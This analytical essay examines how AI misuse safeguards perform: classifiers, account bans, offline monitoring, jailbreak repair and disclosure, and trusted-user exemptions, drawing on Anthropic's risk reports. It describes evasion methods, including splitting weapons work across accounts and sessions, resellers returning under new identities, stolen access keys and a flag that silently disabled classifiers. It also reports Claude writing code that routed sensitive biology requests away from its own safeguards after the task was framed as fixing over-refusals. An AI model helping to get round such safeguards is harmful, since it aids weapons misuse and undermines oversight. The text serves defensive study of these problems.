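One of Anthropic's investigations was, in effect, an unplanned test of how long a ban lasts. In May 2026 the company's biological classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application to study changes that could make a virus more dangerous. The classifier had stopped all the related exchanges, but Anthropic investigated further because the work was to take place at a military research institute. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company does not offer it.

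Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks that carried the traffic, and shared its findings with other AI companies and government authorities. The operator regained access within days, and within weeks was developing the platform through ordinary consumer subscriptions registered under new identities.

The operator ran a business built around evading restrictions, so a novice working alone would probably take longer to return. But a novice might be able to buy access from a reseller like this one, in which case the reseller's skill matters more than the novice's. Anthropic does not allege that the scientists intended harm.

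Anthropic says that it shares intelligence "where appropriate", but outsiders have little data on how often it reports users to the authorities. Its Transparency Hub does give figures for child sexual abuse material, which the company reported to the US clearing house 15,079 times in the first half of 2026. In 12,614 of these reports, software had matched an upload against a database of known images. No such database can identify a dangerous biology conversation, so someone has to judge the user's intent.

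### Reading the logs afterwards

To catch someone whose jailbreak already works, a developer has to re-examine conversations that got past its safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic planned to do this with offline monitoring, in which more powerful classifiers examine the logs. It wanted to identify jailbreaks in use and measure how often new ones appeared.

The company also planned to run these classifiers on its bug bounty traffic. This is a good test of detection because the company already knows that the participants are attacking the system, so it can count how many the monitor misses. However, the test would probably overstate the monitor's performance, since bounty accounts contain long runs of failed attempts that an attacker with a finished jailbreak would not leave. The choice of attacker also matters for other kinds of monitor. In November 2026 the AISI published a case study on how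 the choice of attack policy can make an evaluation of a monitor misleading.

Anthropic reported in February 2026 that it had given offline monitoring a lower priority. It did not explain why the results had been hard to act on, and it published no results from the planned test on bounty traffic. One likely difficulty is the number of false alarms. Suppose, to invent another example, that one conversation in a million is part of an attempt to build a weapon, and that a monitor catches 99 per cent of these but wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest. Out of ten million conversations, it would flag about 10 real cases and 10,000 innocent ones. Reviewers would have to read about a thousand flagged conversations to find each real case, and many of the innocent ones would be about legitimate biology that looks much like weapons work.

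The decision still weakened the original argument. In 2025 Anthropic had listed four ways to learn of a jailbreak that got past every other layer: offline monitoring, the bug bounty, red-teaming and hired intelligence firms. Bounty hunters and red-teamers help only if they find the same weakness as the attacker. Intelligence firms help only if the attacker discusses, sells or buys the jailbreak somewhere they can see. By February the firms had found no universal jailbreaks in private forums, but Anthropic conceded that it couldn't tell whether there were none or the firms had failed to get into the right places. If an attacker tells nobody, the evidence is mostly in Anthropic's own logs.

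In the summer of 2026, Anthropic again named offline monitoring as one of the layers that protect Fable 5 against cyber misuse. It did not explain how it had made the results more useful, or say whether the same applied to biology.

### Harmless requests that add up

Reviewing whole accounts can reduce the number of false alarms. Anthropic says that it investigates patterns of violations and may then act against the account. Suppose that the monitor in the invented example catches only 30 per cent of an attacker's conversations, and the company investigates any account with at least three flags in a month. An attacker who holds 20 conversations that month has a 96 per cent chance of triggering an investigation. An innocent user with 20 conversations has a chance of about one in a million, because three false alarms would rarely fall on the same account.

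This result has two weaknesses. A vaccine researcher's false alarms are not chance events, because their normal work may look suspicious every day. An attacker can also spread the same 20 conversations over ten accounts, two on each, so that no account can reach three flags. The chance of an investigation then falls from 96 per cent to zero unless the company can tell that the accounts belong together. Like banning, this method depends heavily on how well the company knows who its customers are.

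Anthropic's cases show both problems. A manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to obtain goods with civilian and military uses through intermediaries in other countries. Individual requests, such as price enquiries and supplier searches, looked mundane. In another case, a researcher in a country Anthropic does not serve exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on avian influenza. The biological classifiers kept this person off the stronger models, and Anthropic judged that the weaker ones provided mainly clerical help. But the person still had weeks of access, which the company's threat model treats as the most dangerous situation when the model is capable enough.

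Several people may also share one account. Anthropic investigated an account and found that it was a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One customer drafted an entire grant application on a sensitive group of viruses in about an hour. A single customer's activity is easy to miss in such an account, and a ban affects every customer.

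Some services keep no record of what users write, so it cannot be reviewed later. The platform that returned after its ban used such a "zero data retention" service to hide its content, and its customers continued to reach Claude through partners offering the same terms. Many businesses have legitimate confidentiality reasons for wanting these terms. Anthropic concluded from its biology cases that offering the most advanced capabilities safely requires classifiers, checks on users and their institutions, and some data retention together.

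The company also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some had notable potential for misuse. The search shows that investigators can find long-running projects when they know where to look, but its detection rate is unknown because nobody knows how many projects it missed. To estimate that rate, a developer would need testers to pursue a harmless stand-in project for weeks across several accounts, without the investigators knowing which accounts are theirs.

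### Repairing a jailbreak in an afternoon

A developer that finds a jailbreak can train its guards to recognise it. In 2025 Anthropic tested this approach on about 16,000 prompts from the two-month bounty on its prototype classifiers. The researchers split the prompts by date. They had language models write many variations on the attacks in the earlier half, trained a classifier on the results, and tested it on the later half.

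The share of later attacks that succeeded fell from 11 per cent to 0.53 per cent. Creating the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another one to two hours, though Anthropic noted that deploying it could take days. The researchers split the data by date and trained only on attacks they would have had at the time, which makes this a better test than a random split.

The new classifier also blocked more harmless questions. On a set of graduate-level biology questions, the false positive rate rose from 17.9 to 21.5 per cent. If every repair raised the rate by as much, the classifier would block more than half of the set after ten repairs. Anthropic thought it could probably avoid this by adding harmless examples of advanced biology to the training data.

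The experiment can't show how the classifier would perform against new kinds of attack. The later prompts came from the same programme as the earlier ones, so they probably included many variations on earlier methods. The testers were also still attacking the old classifier, whereas a real attacker whose jailbreak stops working will look for gaps in the repair. Anthropic accepted that some future attacks would get round such repairs entirely and require different defences.

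As with Anthropic's other block rates, a high average doesn't rule out a method that still works. If the halves were equal in size, about 42 of the 8,000 later prompts got through, compared with about 880 before, and most of those 42 may have used the same method.

Clymer and colleagues suggest a test that is closer to a real contest between attackers and the developer. When a red-teamer finds a jailbreak, the developer makes several altered versions, gives each to a different tester, and sees how far the testers get while it continues to repair the safeguards. Universal jailbreaks are rare in a good system, so a normal red-team exercise may provide only one or two chances to observe a repair. Testing several versions of each jailbreak gives a steadier estimate and includes people who respond to the repairs. But all the versions come from one jailbreak, so the test doesn't show how well repairs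 work against unrelated attacks.

In its 2025 plan, Anthropic expected that it could often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days, but that an attack revealing a fundamental weakness might require new defences that took weeks or months to build. In practice, repairs were slower than the company had hoped.

### Reporting a jailbreak from outside

A developer can fix a jailbreak only after learning of it, and the person who finds it may not work for the company. Government testers can report their findings directly to the developer. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, OpenAI made repairs and strengthened its monitoring in response to the UK AI Security Institute's findings on GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. thezvi infers from Anthropic's August 2026 report that the institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources.

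Other people who find vulnerabilities often have nobody to report them to. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined 264 companies and found that 36 per cent had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18 per cent explicitly mentioned AI-related risks. In the same month, September 2025, UK AISI's *From bugs to bypasses*, written with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, considered how far cybersecurity's reporting practices could be adapted to AI safeguards. The two bodies thought the new bounties from OpenAI and Anthropic could be useful, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. They also suggested principles for running such programmes. Professional Security says the principles drew on the institute's experience of judging a Gray Swan contest.

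A year later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argued that researchers still had no safe and reliable way to report the jailbreaks they found. Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and Gleave heads FAR.AI. Both have reported jailbreaks, so they have a personal interest in how companies treat people who report them.

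They could find concrete ways to report jailbreaks only at OpenAI and Anthropic. For weapons-related jailbreaks, both companies require finders to join a bounty programme by admission and sign a non-disclosure agreement, then judge submissions by criteria that finders can't see. Looking for harmful answers outside the programme breaks the companies' usage rules, so people who want to help can be banned under measures intended for attackers. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it produced detailed chemical weapons instructions, and received only an automated reply.

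Google considers disclosure programmes the wrong solution because repairing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and relies instead on reporting tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools and found no way to describe a jailbreak method, rather than a single bad answer, or to track a report. They also dispute Google's reason, because some defences can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks. Anthropic's repair experiment supports them for attacks that resemble known ones, but Anthropic also allows weeks or months to repair fundamental weaknesses, which supports Google's view of other attacks. Even when a repair takes months, a company benefits from knowing about the jailbreak because it can watch for its use or restrict access in the meantime.

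Non-disclosure agreements are harder to judge. Secrecy makes sense before a jailbreak is repaired, but Anthropic's agreement also forbids participants to discuss resolved jailbreaks without the company's consent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that the agreements leave it unclear whether a finder may warn a second company whose models have the same weakness. If the finder may not, the jailbreak can keep working on the second company's models after the first has repaired its safeguards. The secrecy also hides how long repairs take, which outsiders need to know to check any argument that relies on rapid repair.

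After the US government's intervention over Fable 5, Anthropic opened a less restrictive channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks on that model. It runs the channel through HackerOne, which also manages its biology bounty. Submissions are unpaid, but anyone can submit a finding without signing an agreement, tell other affected companies and publish the result after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the more open terms to outside pressure, and want the same terms for chemical and biological jailbreaks. The case for openness is somewhat weaker for those jailbreaks, because a published method could still work on another company's model and the possible harm is greater.

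Their proposals partly address this. Researchers would still have to keep dangerous answers and full prompts secret, but after a repair or a fixed period they could describe their work in general terms. Companies would publish their grading criteria and accept reports all year round. In the longer term, an independent clearing house would receive reports, grade them, notify every affected company and government body at once, and publish how long each repair took. It would be modelled on the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled software vulnerabilities this way since 1988. In July 2026, a group of university researchers released a tool that sends reports about AI systems to the same centre, though companies' participation is still voluntary.

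## What records from deployed systems show

In May 2025, Anthropic forecast that highly effective public jailbreaks would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten, a claim that later events could contradict. In February 2026, the company compared this forecast with its own records, and in August and September it published much more about what had happened on its systems. These records cover real users and real failures, but only those that the company noticed.

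### Nine months without a public jailbreak

Anthropic launched the new classifiers in May 2025 and, by February 2026, had not learned of any publicly known universal jailbreak. If the forecast's upper limits had been accurate, such jailbreaks would have been available on 27 to 54 of the roughly 270 days in between.

Seeing no jailbreaks is more surprising if each one would have lasted only a short time. If jailbreaks appear at random and each works for ten days, the forecast implies about three to five of them in nine months, and the chance of seeing none is at most 7 per cent. If each works for a month, the forecast implies only one or two, and the chance of seeing none is between 17 and 41 per cent. The record is better than the forecast in either case, but it could easily be luck if repairs are slow.

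A jailbreak counts as public only if a web search can find it, so the company and the intelligence firms it hires would probably notice a public one. This definition also makes the forecast easier to meet, because a method shared among a few hundred members of a private group would not count.

The firms' failure to find any jailbreaks in private forums is much weaker evidence, as Anthropic concedes. Sellers try to keep the firms from noticing them. Suppose an analyst initially puts the chance that somebody is selling a jailbreak at 50 per cent. Finding nothing lowers that to 17 per cent if the firms would notice such a sale 80 per cent of the time, but only to 47 per cent if they would notice it 10 per cent of the time.

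### How long repairs took

Bounty hunters and outside red teams reported private jailbreaks during those nine months, and the repairs took longer than Anthropic had hoped. Until a weakness is repaired, anyone else who finds it can use it. Anthropic was encouraged that the weaknesses overlapped, because one repair might block several jailbreaks. But if many testers keep finding related weaknesses, an attacker is also more likely to find one.

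Anthropic might repair a public jailbreak faster, because it decides how to respond, and how quickly, partly by whether a jailbreak is widely known. It also considers how general the jailbreak is, how well it preserves the model's abilities, what a repair would cost, and how much the repair would inconvenience legitimate users. It can take longer to repair a jailbreak that only a bounty hunter knows about. The slow repairs of privately known jailbreaks are therefore an imperfect guide to how long a public one would last, and Anthropic had no public case to measure.

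The best-documented interval concerning cyber misuse is the suspension of Fable 5, which lasted more than two weeks before Anthropic brought the model back with new safeguards. Anthropic also had to resolve the US government's export controls during that time, so the length of the suspension does not show how long the technical work took.

In February Anthropic promised to work on its repair times and discuss them again in its next risk report. thezvi says the August report's discussion of classifiers mostly restates earlier ones. The UK AI Security Institute has been more successful than Anthropic's bounty at finding new jailbreaks, so a month with few bounty reports is weak evidence that the classifiers have no serious weaknesses left.

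### Eleven months without the biological classifiers

In a footnote to the February report, Anthropic said that if its output classifiers went down and harmful questions got answers, it would treat this as similar to a period when a universal jailbreak was available, though worse. It expected such events to be rare, but one had been under way since the previous May, affecting only a limited group of people.

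These were the feedback contractors the February report had overlooked. From May 2025, when Anthropic released the first model with the biological classifiers, until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on any traffic through the human-feedback platforms. According to The Next Web, the roughly 50,000 contractors generated about 133 million exchanges, or about 2,700 each on average. The vast majority of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations instead of only rating a fixed set of answers.

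Anthropic left vendors to vet the people they recruited. It later found that screening at many of these vendors was too weak to keep out even the modestly resourced attackers whom the ASL-3 protections are meant to stop.

The cause was a software flag intended only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging of whatever the classifiers would have flagged. Staff who reviewed flagged conversations therefore saw none from these platforms, just as they would have if users had behaved well, and they lacked the record that could have shown them the blocking was off.

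After an outside tip in April 2026, Anthropic confirmed another failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key, which they used to reach models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks because nobody at the company knew about it. For about two of those weeks, it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and found no sign that anyone had taken model weights or customer data.

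### Searching 133 million exchanges for misuse

With no flags to consult, Anthropic had to search the conversations themselves. It had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message that people had sent during the eleven months and flag harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | How many staff read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, using the same platforms | 757 | Not reported |
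| Deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everyone else | 62 | 62 |

The staff found no clearly concerning misuse, but did find a few conversations that could have had harmful as well as legitimate uses.

The red-teaming transcripts are the weak point of this search. Anthropic concedes that an attacker could have gained access through a red-teaming role at one of the vendors. Because red-teamers are supposed to ask dangerous questions, the attacker's transcripts would have looked like ordinary work. Staff read 30 of the 378 transcripts. Even if all 30 were innocent, as many as about 35 of the 378 could have been harmful, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Reading the rest might not settle the matter either, because a transcript doesn't record why the person asked the questions.

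Someone who needs dozens of answers over several weeks can get them in dozens of short conversations, and the average contractor had thousands of exchanges. This weakens one of Anthropic's reasons for thinking that the gap did little harm, which is that most conversations were short. It would be more useful to know how many people kept returning to dangerous subjects.

The most likely explanation is still that nobody tried. Very few people want to build such a weapon, and an attacker would have had little reason to suspect that a feedback job gave access to a model without classifiers. But this explanation depends on attackers being rare, so it would apply equally to a company with no safeguards.

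Anthropic raised its rating of the February risk to low and concluded that the discovery pointed to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". thezvi thinks this is the right thing to worry about and adds that a person who claims to have bypassed the classifiers may well have found a route where they were not running.

During the same eleven months, testers spent thousands of hours attacking the classifiers, while 50,000 people had access to the model without them. Finding routes that lack classifiers is a separate task from testing the classifiers, and it takes much less skill. Anthropic would probably have found the gap in the first week if it had regularly tested every route to the model with one question that the classifiers should block.

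Anthropic says it publishes such failures partly to prompt other developers to check for the same gaps. According to The Next Web, no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Anthropic was more careless than its rivals or just disclosed more.

### People who have permission

Anthropic's trusted-user exemptions deliberately remove the real-time classifiers. In February 2026, the largest commercial arrangement allowed a major life-sciences company up to 10,000 exemptions. A few hundred other people also had exemptions. The contractor gap had accidentally left five times as many people without these classifiers as the largest arrangement allowed.

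Claude Gov, a version of Claude for the US government, also has no classifier requirement. Its users need a Secret or Top Secret clearance and can reach it only through isolated government networks. Anthropic does not limit the number of users and notes that millions of people hold such clearances.

The size of these groups matters even if almost everyone in them is trustworthy. As an illustration, suppose one person in 100,000 would misuse the access to build a weapon. A group of 10,000 would have about a 10 per cent chance of including at least one such person, and a group of 50,000 would have a 39 per cent chance. Vetting should make exempt users safer than a random group of the same size. But employees of a life-sciences company are more likely than feedback contractors to have the training and equipment to act on what they learn, so a bad actor among them would be more dangerous.

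Anthropic tightened its exemption system in November 2025. An exemption for a large organisation used to cover everyone in it. Anthropic now grants exemptions to individual employees who can show a need, so fewer people have access and an outsider has fewer accounts to steal. It still reviews security for the organisation as a whole, and it began to consider whether the organisation's activities or planned use of Claude could substantially increase the overall risk of harm.

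Anthropic's September 2026 threat intelligence report describes criminals, apparently affiliated with the hacking collective ShinyHunters, who stole AI access keys from companies they had broken into and used one key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. Anthropic does not say whether this key came with a biological exemption. If a stolen key did, three weeks would be long enough for the kind of sustained help assumed in Anthropic's bioweapons threat model.

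rud.is notes that Anthropic has also seen attackers use a customer's compromised account or key against that customer's own systems. The company caught several of these attacks only by comparing many requests over time. This is one reason why it is moving towards keeping data for 30 days on its most capable models, including for customers who would prefer that it kept nothing. A 30-day record would expose a burst of suspicious work, but a patient attacker who asked a few questions a week for months would leave much less in any one window.

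### Five biological cases

Anthropic's September report includes five cases of biological research that could support weapons development. Anthropic knew of no other private company that had published this kind of evidence about its own platform, so there is little to compare these cases with. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm.

| Research | Known period of use | What the classifiers did | What the users obtained |
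|---|---|---|---|
| Changes that could make chikungunya virus more dangerous | Active again within days of a ban in May 2026 | Blocked the grant application | Editing of later research documents |
| Adaptation of bird flu to mammals | Several weeks | Kept the researcher on the weakest models | Help with planning, data analysis and writing |
| How relatives of the smallpox virus evade immunity | About an hour | Did not block the work | A complete grant application |
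| A library of venom toxins, meant for new medicines | Not reported | Mostly did not interfere | A database and software for designing toxins |
| Redesign of several toxins | Not reported, but included quarterly reports | Mostly did not interfere | Research help and progress reports |

Anthropic explains what first drew its attention in only one of these five cases, the chikungunya application, which its classifier blocked. All five users were getting around its ban on access from certain countries, and it banned the two toxin researchers for doing so. It traced the smallpox-related account to internet connections shared with a group of accounts it had already banned. A person living in the United States with an ordinary account in their own name would have produced none of these signals, and is closer to the attacker the ASL-3 protections were designed for.

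The bird flu case is the best evidence from real use that the classifiers work on the subjects they cover. When Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4, which the researcher had been using, the researcher switched to Haiku 4.5, another model with lighter protections, rather than to a stronger model. Anthropic does not describe how hard the researcher tried to get past the classifiers, so the case shows that they deterred a committed user, but not that they withstood a sustained attack.

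In the chikungunya case, blocking the requests moved them to other companies' models. The developer of the platform that the scientists used regarded the classifiers as a nuisance to customers, and had already built a system that used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. After the ban, the developer changed the service to send biology questions to more permissive models from the start, and added a test that failed if a sensitive question reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code, because the developer presented the task as a remedy for excessive refusals. Anthropic infers from later documents that the virus research went beyond a funding proposal and continued to advance.

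In a single session, Claude Opus 5 produced the central hypothesis, experimental design, statistical plan and fallback strategies for the smallpox-related grant application. The classifiers allowed this because the project aimed to weaken a virus by removing one of its genes. As Anthropic points out, knowing which genes help a virus evade the immune system is equally useful to someone who wants to preserve or strengthen that ability. A grant application is far from a weapon, and the laboratory already had specialist facilities, but the case shows that a model can do substantial expert planning before anyone would review the logs.

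In the two toxin cases, the classifiers worked as Anthropic intended. It designed them to stop novices from making known weapons of mass destruction, but these researchers were working on new compounds that could become medicines or poisons. One of them told Claude to keep descriptions of a toxin and some viral proteins vague in progress reports. Anthropic concluded that classifiers alone cannot separate good from bad uses of such work, and that it can safely offer its most advanced biological capabilities only through programmes for trusted users. That would give more people exemptions and make vetting them more important.

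None of the five cases involves a novice trying to build a known weapon, so they do little to confirm or refute Anthropic's main claim about the ASL-3 protections, that they would stop such a person. None involves Fable or Mythos either, but Fable 5 was on sale for less than three of the roughly nine months the report covers.

### Weapons engineers and hackers

Anthropic found a team in northern Yemen that repeatedly got past the safeguards to work on conventional weapons, using Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The safeguards blocked many of the team's requests, but the team hid the software's purpose and split the work over many sessions so that no single session revealed what they were building. They test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude to work out why it had failed.

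By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the team had built a set of simulation tools that worked without Claude, so the ban could not take away the help its members had already received. The team had spread a harmful project over requests that looked harmless, an approach that Anthropic expected its biological classifiers to block, and it worked often enough to be useful. The case does not show that the biological classifiers would have failed in the same way, because Anthropic only recently launched a dedicated set for explosives and weapons development.

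People are difficult to judge by their accounts. For example, Anthropic linked nine accounts to a Russia-based group that was developing software for attack drones, and eight of them contained only ordinary freelance work. The members had opened the accounts between late 2025 and early 2026 but did not start the drone project until the middle of May, so their earlier months of harmless use gave no indication of what they would do next.

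The records contain far more successful misuse in cybersecurity. One espionage operation targeted more than 20 organisations and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. Anthropic considers the operation consistent with public reporting on the Russian group Midnight Blizzard. In another case, a suspected ShinyHunters affiliate used AI agents for nearly all of the work of breaking into a software company and extracting data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

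These attacks also take much less time than a biological project. One intruder went from first access to bulk data theft within hours, and another went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Banning an account the following week is too late to help these victims.

### Who is missing from the records

Anthropic published only the cases it considered most notable and novel among those it caught. For a separate analysis of how attackers use AI in cyber operations, it studied 832 cases and left out other banned accounts because it lacked enough detail to assess their techniques. Neither source includes attackers whom Anthropic did not detect.

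Attackers who go undetected probably differ from the ones in the records. Suppose 90 careless attackers and 10 careful ones use a service, and the company catches half of the careless ones but only 5 per cent of the careful ones. It will catch about 45 careless attackers and probably no careful ones, so its records will make attackers look careless even though one in ten is careful. In biology, Anthropic similarly regards openly stated malicious intent as a sign that a person is not very sophisticated.

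Some attackers also never appear in these records because they use other models. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, a law firm's commentary, warns that the more sophisticated ones may choose open-source models or other providers to avoid monitoring, and concludes that Anthropic's data probably understates what the most capable attackers are doing. The September report contains direct evidence that some users turn to other models. The chikungunya platform sent its most sensitive requests elsewhere, and a China-based researcher building software to target air defences ran a privately hosted model alongside Claude.

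Better safeguards could make this problem worse. If Anthropic's classifiers drive serious attackers to a competitor, its records will show fewer cases even though the number of attackers has not changed. A fall in reported misuse at one company could also mean its detection has got worse, as it did when the flag on the feedback platforms switched off the logging. To tell these explanations apart, an outsider would need records from several companies for the same period and an estimate of how many attackers each company misses.
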